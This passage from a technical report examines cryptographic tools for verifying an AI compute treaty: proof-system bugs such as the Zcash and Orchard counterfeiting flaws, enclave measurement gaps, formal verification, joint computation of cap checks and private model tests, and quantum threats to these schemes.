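Of the 141 vulnerabilities, 124 could let someone prove a false statement, 14 affected valid proofs and 3 could leak private data. Most of this risk therefore falls on the verifying state. Leaks may be rarer in the sample than under a treaty, because some of the systems use proofs only to save computation and have no private data to leak. Chaliasos and colleagues caution that many of the reports came without a working attack. The counts show what kinds of flaw reviewers find, but not how many remain.

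A flaw that blocks valid proofs would leave an honest state unable to prove its compliance. If the treaty treated a missing proof as a refusal to cooperate, the state would be wrongly judged uncooperative. The treaty would need a fallback, such as running the same check in a jointly guarded enclave.

A missing constraint in a zkVM affects every program it runs, because all programs share one set of equations. In 2025 RISC Zero, the maker of a widely used zkVM, disclosed a missing constraint that affected a whole class of instructions, including division, and could have let a dishonest prover prove false results. The same year, engineers patched a flaw in the proofs behind confidential transfers on the Solana blockchain. The code left some values out of the hash that produces the Fiat-Shamir challenges, which could have allowed forged proofs.

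### The Zcash flaw

The cryptocurrency Zcash lets its users hide the amounts they send. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each hidden payment follows the rules, so anyone who can prove false statements can create money. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found a flaw that made this possible. The company disclosed it eleven months later (Electric Coin Company, 2019).

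The error was in a design published in 2014, whose setup procedure required participants to compute some numbers that the prover never needed. Anyone who had those numbers could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. Zcash's software left them out of the files it distributed, but they remained in the public transcript of the setup ceremony. A Microsoft researcher examined the design in 2015 and found a different mistake but not this one. Cryptographers at the company behind Zcash also missed it when they tried to write a security proof for the design.

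Four people kept the secret for eight months. They deleted the transcript, said it had gone missing by accident, and hid the fix in an upgrade that took effect in October 2018.

The company believes that nobody used the flaw, but its evidence is circumstantial. Few people had the skill to find it, few had downloaded the transcript, and a search of the records did not turn up the traces that an attack might have left. The company also watched the number of coins in the hidden pool, which anyone can calculate because deposits and withdrawals are public. But this total can look normal even after fraud. If honest users deposit 100 coins and a counterfeiter withdraws 30 false ones, the total is 70, and the fraud becomes visible only when the honest users try to withdraw more than that.

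### It happened again in 2026

Orchard, a newer hidden pool in Zcash, opened in May 2022 with a different proof system. Its circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number in many small steps. According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the circuit's equations forced every step to use the same point but didn't force that point to be the right one. A cheater who chose another point could have spent the same coin repeatedly.

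The missing constraint survived for four years and through multiple audits (BlockSec, 2026). Taylor Hornby, whom a Zcash non-profit had hired to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May 2026 while reviewing the circuit with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. On a private test network, his attack produced unlimited false coins that nobody could tell from real ones, according to Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*. They think it unlikely that anyone used the flaw earlier, but say that cryptography alone cannot settle the question because the proof would have hidden the false values as private inputs.

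Zcash's developers replaced Orchard with a new pool in July and now let coins leave the old one only through the public count. If counterfeit coins exist, the count will reveal them once users try to withdraw more in total than they deposited. On 30 July the new pool held about 410,000 coins and Orchard still held about 3.29 million, according to the investment firm Galaxy. Two months after the discovery, it was therefore still unknown whether any counterfeit coins existed.

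A treaty could use chip counts in a similar way, because the number of chips limits how many operations a cluster can perform, even if the checking code is wrong.

### Settings outside the signed hash

Enclaves can have a problem similar to a missing constraint. The measurement, the hash in the signed report, covers only what the chip hashes as it loads the enclave. If the program later reads something else that changes its behaviour, the report will look the same.

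Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, 8 of them severe, when it reviewed WhatsApp's private AI service before launch. The service runs inside enclaves so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read users' messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded a settings file after the chip had taken the measurement. A dishonest employee could have used that file to make the enclave run extra code, such as a program to copy every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. The measurement also left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware the machine has. A false table could have given an imaginary device access to the enclave's memory.

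In a treaty check, the gap could be a settings file that lists the number formats whose operations the program counts. Suppose the run used 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a tenth of them in 8-bit arithmetic. If the inspected state deleted the 8-bit line from the file, the program would count 9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and return "within the limit". The measurement would still match the one the verifying state had calculated itself.

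Meta now accepts only harmless characters in the settings and rejects known dangerous ones. It also added start-up software that checks the hardware tables, so any tampering changes the measurement. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure every piece of data the enclave loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Gloria Z thinks gaps like these are perhaps the most likely way for an enclave check to fail.

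She warns that a careless method of hashing a model's weights can also leave gaps. For example, joining the numbers end to end would turn both "12, 3" and "1, 23" into "123", so two different models could have the same hash even with a sound hash function.

### What each failure leaves behind

| | Missing constraint in a proof | Setting outside the measurement | Mistake in the agreed program |
|---|---|---|---|
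| Evidence that remains | a proof that looks like any other | a valid report, and perhaps the altered file | a valid proof or report, and code that contains the mistake |
| Who could tell that a state had used it | nobody, from the proof alone | inspectors who had kept a copy of the machine's disk | nobody, from the verdict alone |
| How to recheck an old verdict | a new proof about the same log | a new run with every setting measured | a new run or proof with corrected code |

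Rechecking would be easier under a treaty than it was for Zcash, whose users are anonymous and could not be made to prove their old payments again. A treaty has one known inspected state, which published the Merkle root of its log before the check. After the two states correct the code, the verifying state can demand a new verdict on the same root. An honest state can supply it, but a state that used the flaw would have to find another one in the corrected code.

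For this to work, the treaty must require the inspected state to keep its logs and other private inputs, and must count their loss as a failed check. The log should be easy to store, and a large cluster also has room for the saved weights needed to audit the training arithmetic.

### Proving that the code is right

In formal verification, people write a mathematical proof that code meets a specification, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers all of them, including those only a cheater would choose.

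The tools are improving quickly. In June 2026, after the Orchard flaw became public, two zkSecurity consultants spent a week auditing the corrected code. With help from AI, they proved in the proof assistant Lean that the entire Orchard circuit accepts only valid payments. StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) describes Lean proofs that the company published in July for the rules of another privacy system.

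These proofs apply to a description of the circuit, which may differ from the code that runs. By early May 2026, oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* had proved in Lean that Orchard's method of multiplying curve points gives the right answer. A few weeks later, Hornby found the missing constraint in the code for that multiplication. The proof covered the mathematical method, but not whether the deployed circuit contained every equation the method needed.

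zkSecurity acknowledges the same limitation in its own work. AI tools helped translate the circuit by hand into a form that Lean could handle, and nothing automatically checks that the translation matches the original. One of Orchard's components, for example, gives a wrong result for an empty message. The AI-written translation avoided this by accepting only messages with at least one part, so the proof went through. Orchard never uses empty messages, but a treaty circuit that reused the component might. zkSecurity still thinks its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the circuit as a whole, and it is building a version that a computer can match to the original code.

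The rest of the proof system is less thoroughly verified. oxarbitrage's work assumes, without proof, that the check on copied values and the commitment scheme are sound. zkSecurity also mentions that the SHA-256 circuit in the same library has serious known flaws, which do not affect Orchard because it never uses that circuit. Treaty checks that rely on proofs about SHA-256 roots would need a SHA-256 circuit.

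Formal verification also cannot show that the specification matches the treaty's meaning. If both states forgot to include 8-bit operations in the specification, a perfect proof would confirm that the code leaves them out too.

### Two teams and many reviewers

Each state could write its own version of the checking program from the same agreed text. The inspected state would run both versions on its log, and the verdict would count only if the two results matched. A cheater would then have to exploit a mistake in each version. The states could also run both versions on test logs before the first real check, and any disagreement between the results would reveal a mistake or an unclear rule.

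Having independent teams write the checking code does not help when the mistake is in the design they all follow. Several projects wrote their own software from the 2014 design behind Zcash, and some of them copied a flaw in it. Another researcher's adaptation of the design had the same flaw.

Separate reviewers also find different problems. A second firm, NCC Group, audited WhatsApp's system and found network connections that a compromised host could have used to send data out, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits found the unmeasured settings and that at first nothing checked the Nvidia accelerators. Trail of Bits thinks many of the problems would have been found earlier if developers had tested what happens when components misbehave. The treaty equivalent would be for teams from both states to try to get a false pass on practice logs.

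Publishing the code lets many more people look for mistakes, but it also helps the inspected state's own experts, who have no reason to report what they find. Orchard's code was open for four years before anyone reported the flaw, which is some cause for worry. AI tools may help both sides find flaws sooner. It would be safest to publish the code well before the treaty relies on it and to pay outsiders for the flaws they find.

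### Changing the code under a treaty

However careful the review, the states should expect to find mistakes after the treaty has taken effect. They could agree in advance on a procedure like this:

1. Both states keep a list of approved versions. Each entry holds the hashes of the source code, the compiler, the finished program and its settings, and for a proof also the verifying key, a short summary of the circuit that the checker uses.
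2. Either state can suspend a version immediately without giving a reason, because the reason might show the other how to cheat before a fix exists.
3. During a suspension, the states rely on chip counts and guards, and the inspected state keeps publishing the roots of its logs.
4. Both states review the corrected version, compile it themselves and add it to the list.
5. The inspected state provides new verdicts on the old roots by a fixed date.

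Zcash's emergency repair followed a similar order. The developers first blocked all Orchard payments, since a direct fix would have revealed too much about the flaw, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026). The first attempt failed because of coordination problems, but a second succeeded a few hours later. The corrected circuit took effect on 3 June, five days after the flaw's discovery. It has its own verifying key, so the network can tell proofs made with the faulty circuit from later ones.

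Two governments would probably take longer to fix a flaw, and a state could stall by abusing its right to suspend checks. A deadline would limit this. Once it passed, the suspending state would have to explain the problem to both sides' experts or accept the old version again. A government that quietly repaired a flaw, as the Zcash company did in 2018, would also risk looking as if it had been exploiting it.

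Corrections can introduce new mistakes. zkSecurity found no current flaw in Orchard's corrected circuit, but it found places where a later change could remove a protection without being noticed. Each update therefore needs the same review as the original code, including a new formal proof.

With enclaves, manufacturers also update the firmware on their own schedule, which neither state controls. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat a firmware version as insecure as soon as someone finds a flaw in it, so the approved list has to include firmware versions. The verifying state also needs a reliable source for the version number. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software accepted whatever number the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta now checks the number against a certificate that AMD signs.

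## Could the two sides compute the verdict together?

An enclave or a proof uses secrets from only the inspected state. But two states might cap their combined computing, and neither may want to tell the other its total. Secure multiparty computation is a protocol that lets several parties compute a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. Each state keeps its machines and records, does its part of the computation on its own computers, and exchanges messages with the other that look random.

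Cryptographers judge such a protocol against an imaginary trusted referee who collects the inputs, computes the result and announces nothing else. The protocol is secure if a cheater can do no more harm than it could with the referee.

### Adding two secret totals

Suppose the cap is 60 units, where a unit is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. State A has used 23 units and State B 31. In additive secret sharing, each state splits its total into two random-looking shares that add up to it. The arithmetic is again modulo 97.

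| | True value | State A holds | State B holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's total | 23 | 70 | 50 |
| State B's total | 31 | 40 | 88 |
| Sum | 54 | 13 | 41 |

State A picks 70 at random and sends B the number 50, because 70 + 50 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 97. State B picks 88 and sends A the number 40. B learns nothing from the 50, because every total from 0 to 96 is equally likely to produce it. Each state then adds the number it kept to the number it received and takes the remainder. The results, 13 and 41, are shares of the combined total, 54, which neither state has seen.

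Once the states have exchanged shares, they can add any number of values without further messages. But they cannot reveal the 13 and the 41, because these add up to 54, and A would subtract its own 23 to learn B's total. (Three or more states could publish their sum, as long as the others did not pool their totals to work out the remaining state's.) Two states have to compare the hidden sum with 60 and reveal only whether it is higher. Even that tells A that B has used at most 37 units.

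### Why comparing takes more work

To compare hidden numbers, the states work through their binary digits, which requires multiplication. For example, the carry from adding two digits is their product, because it is 1 only if both digits are 1. Neither state can multiply hidden numbers alone, because it holds only part of each one.

Donald Beaver published the usual solution in 1991. Suppose the states hold shares of 6 and 5 and want shares of the product. They also hold shares of two random numbers, say 20 and 11, and of their product, 220, all prepared in advance. They reveal only the differences, 6 − 20 = −14 and 5 − 11 = −6, which show nothing about the 6 and the 5 because the 20 and the 11 are random. The product is then

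220 + (−14) × 11 + (−6) × 20 + (−14) × (−6) = 30

This formula only adds hidden numbers or multiplies them by public ones, so each state can compute its share of 30 without sending more messages. Multiplying two hidden numbers together uses up one prepared set of numbers, and each state has to send two values and wait for the other's.

A total of 10<sup>26</sup> has 87 binary digits, so the cap check needs only a few hundred such multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Waiting for messages takes most of the time. *Beyond Latency* (2026), a study of the overhead of private computation, tested long-distance networks with a round trip of 70 milliseconds and local ones with a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds. A hundred exchanges in sequence would take seven seconds over the long-distance network and two milliseconds over the local one. The study treats the long-distance figures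 as realistic because parties who must not collude are unlikely to keep their servers in the same building.

### Curious parties, cheating parties and helpers

The protocol so far is secure against a curious party that follows the rules (called semi-honest), but not against one that cheats. If B entered 21 in the comparison instead of 41, the hidden total would fall by 20 and nothing would look wrong. Stronger protocols attach a secret tag to every share, like the tags in designated-verifier proofs, so an altered share no longer matches its tag. This takes more computation and communication, but only a little more for a cap check.

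Adding a third party makes the protocols faster if at most one of the three is dishonest, and the honest majority can finish even if the third quits. A third party can also prepare the random numbers for multiplication, but if it told State B about the 20, B could turn −14 back into 6. Rival governments would therefore need a third state that neither suspects of working with the other. Two parties can instead prepare the numbers themselves through oblivious transfer, which is slower but doesn't require trusting a third party.

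### Learning the answer and quitting

Two-party protocols have another weakness, even in a coin toss. Suppose A commits to heads or tails, B announces its choice, and A then opens its commitment. The toss counts as heads if the choices match. A knows the result as soon as B announces its choice, and can claim that its computer crashed if it dislikes the result. If B then tosses a coin alone, A gets the result it wants three times out of four.

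Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party protocol can remove this advantage. If honest parties always agree on the result, one party can choose when to quit and so shift the probability of an outcome by at least 1/(8*r* + 2) in a protocol with *r* rounds. With ten rounds, that is about 1.2 percentage points. More rounds can reduce the advantage.

Cryptographers long took this to mean that two parties could compute nothing useful with complete fairness, which guarantees that if one gets the answer, so does the other. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, showed that complete fairness is possible for some functions, including determining which of two numbers is larger. The cap check is such a comparison. B subtracts its 31 from the cap of 60, leaving 29, and the states check whether A's 23 is more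 than 29.

After a joint preparation that hides the answer, the states exchange messages in 60 rounds, one for each possible value. A learns the answer in round 23 and B in round 29. If A quits in round 25, B assumes that A's number was 25, compares it with 29 and correctly concludes that the states are within the cap. If A's number had been 35, which would break the cap, B would have learned of the breach in round 29, before A did.

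The number of rounds grows with the number of possible values, so the states would have to round their totals to whole units. Either side can still quit a fair protocol early. If A quit in round 1, B would assume that A's number was 1 and conclude that the cap had been kept. Cryptographers accept this because A has learned nothing, but a treaty would have to treat quitting as a refusal to cooperate. That rule would also remove most of the benefit of quitting a coin toss.

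### A false number gives a false verdict

The main limit is that neither the protocol nor the imaginary referee can check whether the inputs are true. If B had used 45 units, the combined total would be 68, over the cap. But B could enter 31 instead, and the protocol would return the wrong verdict even though it ran correctly.

The states can at least tie the inputs to earlier declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) describes a way to do this for North Korea. The United States had wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, but it could also have used the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed.

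A 2019 proposal would have North Korea put its whole declaration into a Merkle tree and publish only the root. The tree would have a block for each of 151,200 grid points, spaced about a mile apart across the country. The expected 100 to 200 sites would fill only a tiny share of the blocks, but the empty ones would contain commitments too, so outsiders couldn't tell which were empty. North Korea would open one block at a time as the talks progressed, and inspectors would visit the site. Each block could have layers, so that North Korea could reveal the type of site first and the number of warheads only before an inspection.

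The escrow also helps expose omissions. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the declaration covered them. If the declaration did not cover them, a special inspection would follow. Philippe and colleagues note that inspectors would gain more confidence by picking sites at random, although North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that adds zero-knowledge proofs to such commitments, so that a state can show it is keeping to a treaty's limits without revealing the data.

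An AI treaty could use the same structure for data centres, with each block recording the number of chips and the operations performed. The joint cap check would then accept only totals that match the published roots. Checking a SHA-256 hash inside the joint computation takes more than 20,000 single-bit multiplications, so the hash checks would be the largest part of the work, but still manageable for short records. Inspectors would still have to visit sites to catch a state that had committed to false numbers.

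### Satellites that must not collide

Satellite operators face a similar problem. They could predict collisions better if they shared precise orbits, but many regard these as commercial or military secrets. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided and left more than 2,000 trackable fragments, according to a thesis by Varkel (2026). In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked cryptographers to develop joint computation for predicting collisions, according to Scientific American. Because a joint computation protocol is public, each operator can write its own software without having to trust anyone else's.

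Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, built an early system for calculating satellite collision risk privately. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, then did the calculation with only two parties. It requires a difficult double integral but took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Their security proof covers semi-honest parties, and they show how to add tags to guard against cheating. Varkel's thesis describes ShareSat, a current project exploring the idea.

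The satellite calculation is harder than a cap check, so the example shows that joint computation is practical for small treaty tasks. It is weaker evidence that states would enter honest data, because an operator that enters a false orbit risks losing its own satellite, while a state that understates its computing power benefits.

### Running a language model jointly

Joint computation would be especially useful for testing models, because the verifying state may also have secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, where the questions may contain dangerous knowledge. An inspected state that saw the questions could also train its model to pass the test. With joint computation, the inspected state would supply the weights and the verifying state would supply the questions.

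*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models in this way. The table gives published results for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and the review's projections for a model with 405 billion.

| System | Setting | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Projected time at 405 billion |
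|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | two parties and a helper, accelerators | 23–38 s, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of prepared keys | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | three parties, 20-gigabit local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | two parties, ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 13 hours |
| NEXUS | homomorphic encryption, four A100s | 28 minutes (estimated) | not given | 23 hours |

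PUMA's figure leaves out prompt processing time. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token. NEXUS uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. NEXUS takes roughly 10,000 times the ordinary running time.

In joint computation, the nonlinear functions between the matrix multiplications, such as softmax, take longer than the multiplications themselves because they need comparisons and many rounds of messages. Distance between the two sides slows the computation further. Das and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit link.

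A test with 500 multiple-choice questions needs only one token per answer. At five minutes per token, a 7-billion-parameter model would finish in about 42 hours. A 405-billion-parameter model would take about 271 days at BumbleBee's projected speed. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party kept its data private, but the demonstration depended on protected hardware.

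The largest model that anyone has run with full protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, apart from designs that use only part of the model for each token, but speeds are still improving. In June 2026, *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the time for BERT-large, a model with about 340 million parameters, from SIGMA's 4.0 seconds to 3.0 on two accelerators. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, however, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, and only four protect against cheating. Some faster results depend on easier conditions. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) runs a 72-billion-parameter model on a rented accelerator while hiding the user's text, but the weights are public and the user's own machine does the steps between the matrix multiplications.

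Computing a full training run together is impractical. Das and colleagues put the overhead of private inference at 1,000 to 100,000 times. Even at 1,000 times, roughly the overhead of VeriLoRA's proofs, each of the example run's 100,000 steps would take a day. Training can spread some of the overhead across the tokens of a long text, but the overhead would have to fall below four times for the run to finish within a year. Training also needs a backward pass, which inference systems do not perform. To do its share of the work, the verifying state would need a cluster comparable to the one it was checking.

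### Small tasks that need both sides

Joint computation therefore suits treaty tasks with small inputs. Two states could use it to check totals against a cap or to compare declarations. Suppose one state's companies have sold 50,000 AI chips to the other, which keeps a secret register of chips by serial number. A joint computation could count how many of the sold chips are missing from the register without showing either list to the other side. Exchanging hashed lists would not keep them private, because serial numbers are easy to guess.

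The states could also choose together which log blocks to audit. If the verifying state chose alone, it could pick the blocks it most wanted to read, and if the inspected state chose alone, it would avoid any it had falsified. For a log of 300,000 blocks, each state commits to a random number, and then both reveal their numbers. If the numbers are 212,406 and 158,990, their sum is 371,396, and subtracting 300,000 gives 71,396, so the audit opens block 71,396. The inspected state must publish the log's root beforehand, and a state that refuses to reveal its number fails the check.

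Secret sharing can also divide control of a key. The inspected state could encrypt its old logs and saved weights, leave a copy at a guarded site, and split the key so that each state held one share. Neither could then read the files alone, but either could block access by withholding its share.

A third state could break such a deadlock. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the starting value of a straight line. If the key is 58 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the three states receive 62, 66 and 70. Any two of them can combine their values to reconstruct the line and find 58, but one state alone learns nothing about the key. The inspected state could no longer block an inspection, but it would have to trust the third state not to open the files secretly with its rival.

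## Would the cryptography last as long as the treaty?

A thirty-year treaty signed in 2027 would run until 2057. A verdict has to be unforgeable when the verifying state checks it, and for longer if either state may reopen old cases. Secrets need protection for as long as they matter, because a rival could store today's messages and decode them years later.

If someone builds a machine in 2040 that breaks the treaty's cryptography, a proof that the verifying state checked in 2030 still counts, because nobody could have forged it then. But a message that the verifying state stored in 2030 becomes readable. The leak does little harm if the message concerns weights that were obsolete after five years, but if it concerns a military use that stays sensitive for thirty years, the inspected state is exposed for the last twenty. President Trump cited this risk of collecting data now and decrypting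 it later in the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, June 2026).

### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer is the machine cryptographers worry about most. In the earlier ceremony example, two states hid secret numbers by raising 2 to a secret power and publishing the remainder after division by 23. Real ceremonies use points on an elliptic curve, and no ordinary computer could recover the secret from these in any realistic time. A large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm also computes private keys from public ones, which breaks elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange as well as RSA, an older public-key method.

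| Part of a check | After a quantum break |
|---|---|
| Enclave signatures (elliptic curves or RSA) | the inspected state can forge reports |
| Key exchange with elliptic curves | anyone who stored the encrypted traffic can read it |
| Pairing-based proofs, and zkLLMPoT's curves without pairings | the inspected state can forge proofs |
| Hash-based proofs and Merkle roots | expected to hold |
| Symmetric encryption with 256-bit keys | expected to hold |
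| Designated-verifier proofs | expected to hold if the two sides set them up without elliptic curves |

A quantum computer would do the same damage to enclaves as a stolen key. Manufacturers publish the public half of their root keys, so the inspected state could compute the private half and certify chips that never existed. A register of approved machines would not help, because it lists each machine's public key, and the state could compute the private key from that.

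A state with a large enough quantum computer could recover the setup secret of a pairing-based proof system from the published parameters, even if every participant in the setup ceremony had destroyed their secret number. It would need the quantum computer only once and could then forge proofs on a laptop. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) warns of such reusable exploits in some cryptocurrencies.

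Symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same key, is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum attack, would find a 128-bit key in about 2<sup>64</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, but the steps have to run one after another. At a million steps per second, that would take about 585,000 years. A million machines would be only a thousand times faster, so they would still need about 585 years. With a 256-bit key, the number of steps rises to about 2<sup>128</sup>.

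### How large a machine?

No quantum computer can do any of this yet. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts current devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, the error-prone hardware units that store quantum information. A long computation needs logical qubits, which error correction keeps reliable, and each logical qubit requires many physical ones.

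Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, published an estimate for superconducting hardware in March 2026. Cain, Xu and colleagues analysed neutral-atom machines in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). IonQ, which sells trapped-ion quantum computers, followed in September. The French company Alice & Bob published its figures in October, according to Clubic's *Le chiffrement qui protège les banques en ligne pourrait céder*.

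| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break one 256-bit elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 10,000 to 26,000 | about 10 days at best |
| IonQ, September 2026 | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | under 30,000 | 62 minutes |

A machine that takes weeks to break a key would be fast enough to use against a treaty, because root keys and setup parameters stay public for years, though it would be of little use against a payment that clears in ten minutes. Pairing-based proofs use different curves from the one in most of these estimates, and some are larger, so breaking those would take somewhat more computation.

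All four estimates come from people who build quantum computers and have an interest in appearing close to success. IonQ says it will have a 10,000-qubit machine in 2027, and that a machine able to run this attack fits its plans for about 2028. Cain and colleagues, who propose an equally small machine, say today's most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits.

The estimates have nonetheless fallen quickly. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), the Alice & Bob paper, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 3.14 days and 22,593 physical qubits, about a fortieth of the number in Google's 2025 estimate. Doubling the assumed error rate raises this only to 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days. Entrants in an open contest are also reducing the resources needed for the main step of the elliptic-curve attack. By late July the best-scoring entry used 1,151 logical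 qubits, according to Żarski and colleagues, and *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an October entry that uses 893.

Public estimates may also lag behind private ones. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of better attacks, and they withheld their own circuits and released a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist instead. The proof's outer layer is Groth16, a pairing-based system, so the proof would stop being convincing once someone built a machine that could run the circuits. A state with such a machine would have good reason to keep it secret, so the treaty's members cannot count on an announcement.

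### Why a commitment cannot hide and bind perfectly

A commitment is perfectly hiding if even a computer with unlimited power cannot tell what is inside, and perfectly binding if even such a computer cannot open it to anything else. No commitment can be both. If it hides perfectly, the published value must fit every possible content, so a powerful enough computer can find another way to open it. If only one content fits, the same computer can try them all and read the secret.

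Suppose a treaty caps computing at 5 units a year and the inspected state has used 7. The state picks a random number, 4, and publishes as its commitment the remainder of 2<sup>7</sup> × 8<sup>4</sup> after division by 23, which is 3. The verifying state can't learn the total from this, because every total from 0 to 10 gives 3 with some random number. A total of 4, for example, gives 3 with the random number 5, since 2<sup>4</sup> × 8<sup>5</sup> also leaves 3. To find that 5, the inspected state has to know that 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>. Nobody could work out the equivalent today for the much larger numbers used in practice, but a quantum computer could. The state could then open its old commitment as 4 and appear to have complied.

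The state could also publish 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. This fixes the random number at 4, so the state can never change the total from 7. But a quantum computer could work back from 16 to 4 and calculate the total.

| Commitment | Old secrets after a quantum break | Old records after a quantum break |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly hiding | stay hidden | the inspected state can reopen them falsely |
| Perfectly binding, with elliptic curves | a rival that stored the commitments can read them | nobody can change them |
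| SHA-256 with a long random number | expected to stay hidden | expected to stay fixed |

Even with a hash, the length of the random number matters. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results. If the state adds a 128-bit random number to the data, almost certainly none of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible random numbers will make a wrong guess at the data match the hash, so a computer with unlimited power could recognise the right guess. If the random number has 512 bits, every guess matches the hash with some random number, so no computer could tell which guess is right. The longer number adds only 48 more bytes to each block.

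If the two states had to give up one of these properties, there is a strong case for keeping perfect hiding, because the inspected state cannot take back a message that its rival has already stored. The verifying state can protect itself against false reopening by having the records committed again before the old method fails. But it would bear the risk that the method is broken in secret, so it should agree to perfect hiding only if the treaty also requires regular renewal.

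### Zero knowledge that outlives its mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs involve the same choice. In statistical zero knowledge, a simulator without the private input can produce conversations so close to the real ones that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. In computational zero knowledge, this holds only against computers with realistic power, so a rival could store the proof and extract information about the private input decades later.

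Results from the late 1980s imply, under a widely believed conjecture, that no general method of proof can both keep its secrets from an observer with unlimited computing power and stop a cheater with unlimited computing power from proving false claims. A treaty proof about an arbitrary program must therefore rely on the limits of real computers for either its secrecy or its soundness. Groth16, with properly generated parameters, relies on them only for soundness, so a rival that had stored old proofs would still learn nothing from them if quantum computers later broke the cryptography.

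Hash-based proofs depend on the hash function both to prevent false proofs and to keep the private input secret. They hide the input only if designers add random values to the records that the verifier opens, and some zkVMs built to save computation for blockchains leave these values out. A treaty would have to require them.

Designated-verifier proofs would expose more than hash-based proofs if their cryptography were broken. During the exchange, the verifying state receives a masked copy of every private value. The masks are generated from short seeds, and their secrecy depends on a problem that cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve. If someone solved it, a rival that had stored the exchange could remove the masks and read the entire log. A hash-based proof would reveal less because, at 200 kilobytes, it is too small to contain the log.

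### Standards and official dates

In August 2024 the US standards institute NIST published three standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA make signatures. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, while the other two rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Żarski and colleagues, as of 30 September 2026 NIST had not finished a fourth standard, FN-DSA, and was still preparing HQC, a second method for setting up keys.

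The June executive order gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key setup, and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures. Changing key setup first makes sense because a rival can already store encrypted traffic to decrypt later, while forging a signature requires a working quantum computer. Other systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. These dates do not cover national security systems, which follow separate rules and might include a treaty's equipment. The EU wants its critical infrastructure to finish by 2030, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*.

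The order also directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms. China is developing its own, and in February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. A treaty between the United States and China would probably have to accept algorithms from both programmes.

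New quantum-resistant algorithms can be broken without a quantum computer. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's process, in about an hour. HAWK, a signature scheme, survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, but its designers withdrew it in July 2026 after researchers published a way to recover its keys with much less computation. Żarski and colleagues stress that "quantum-resistant" means only that nobody knows of an efficient quantum attack.

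### What the chips and proof systems support

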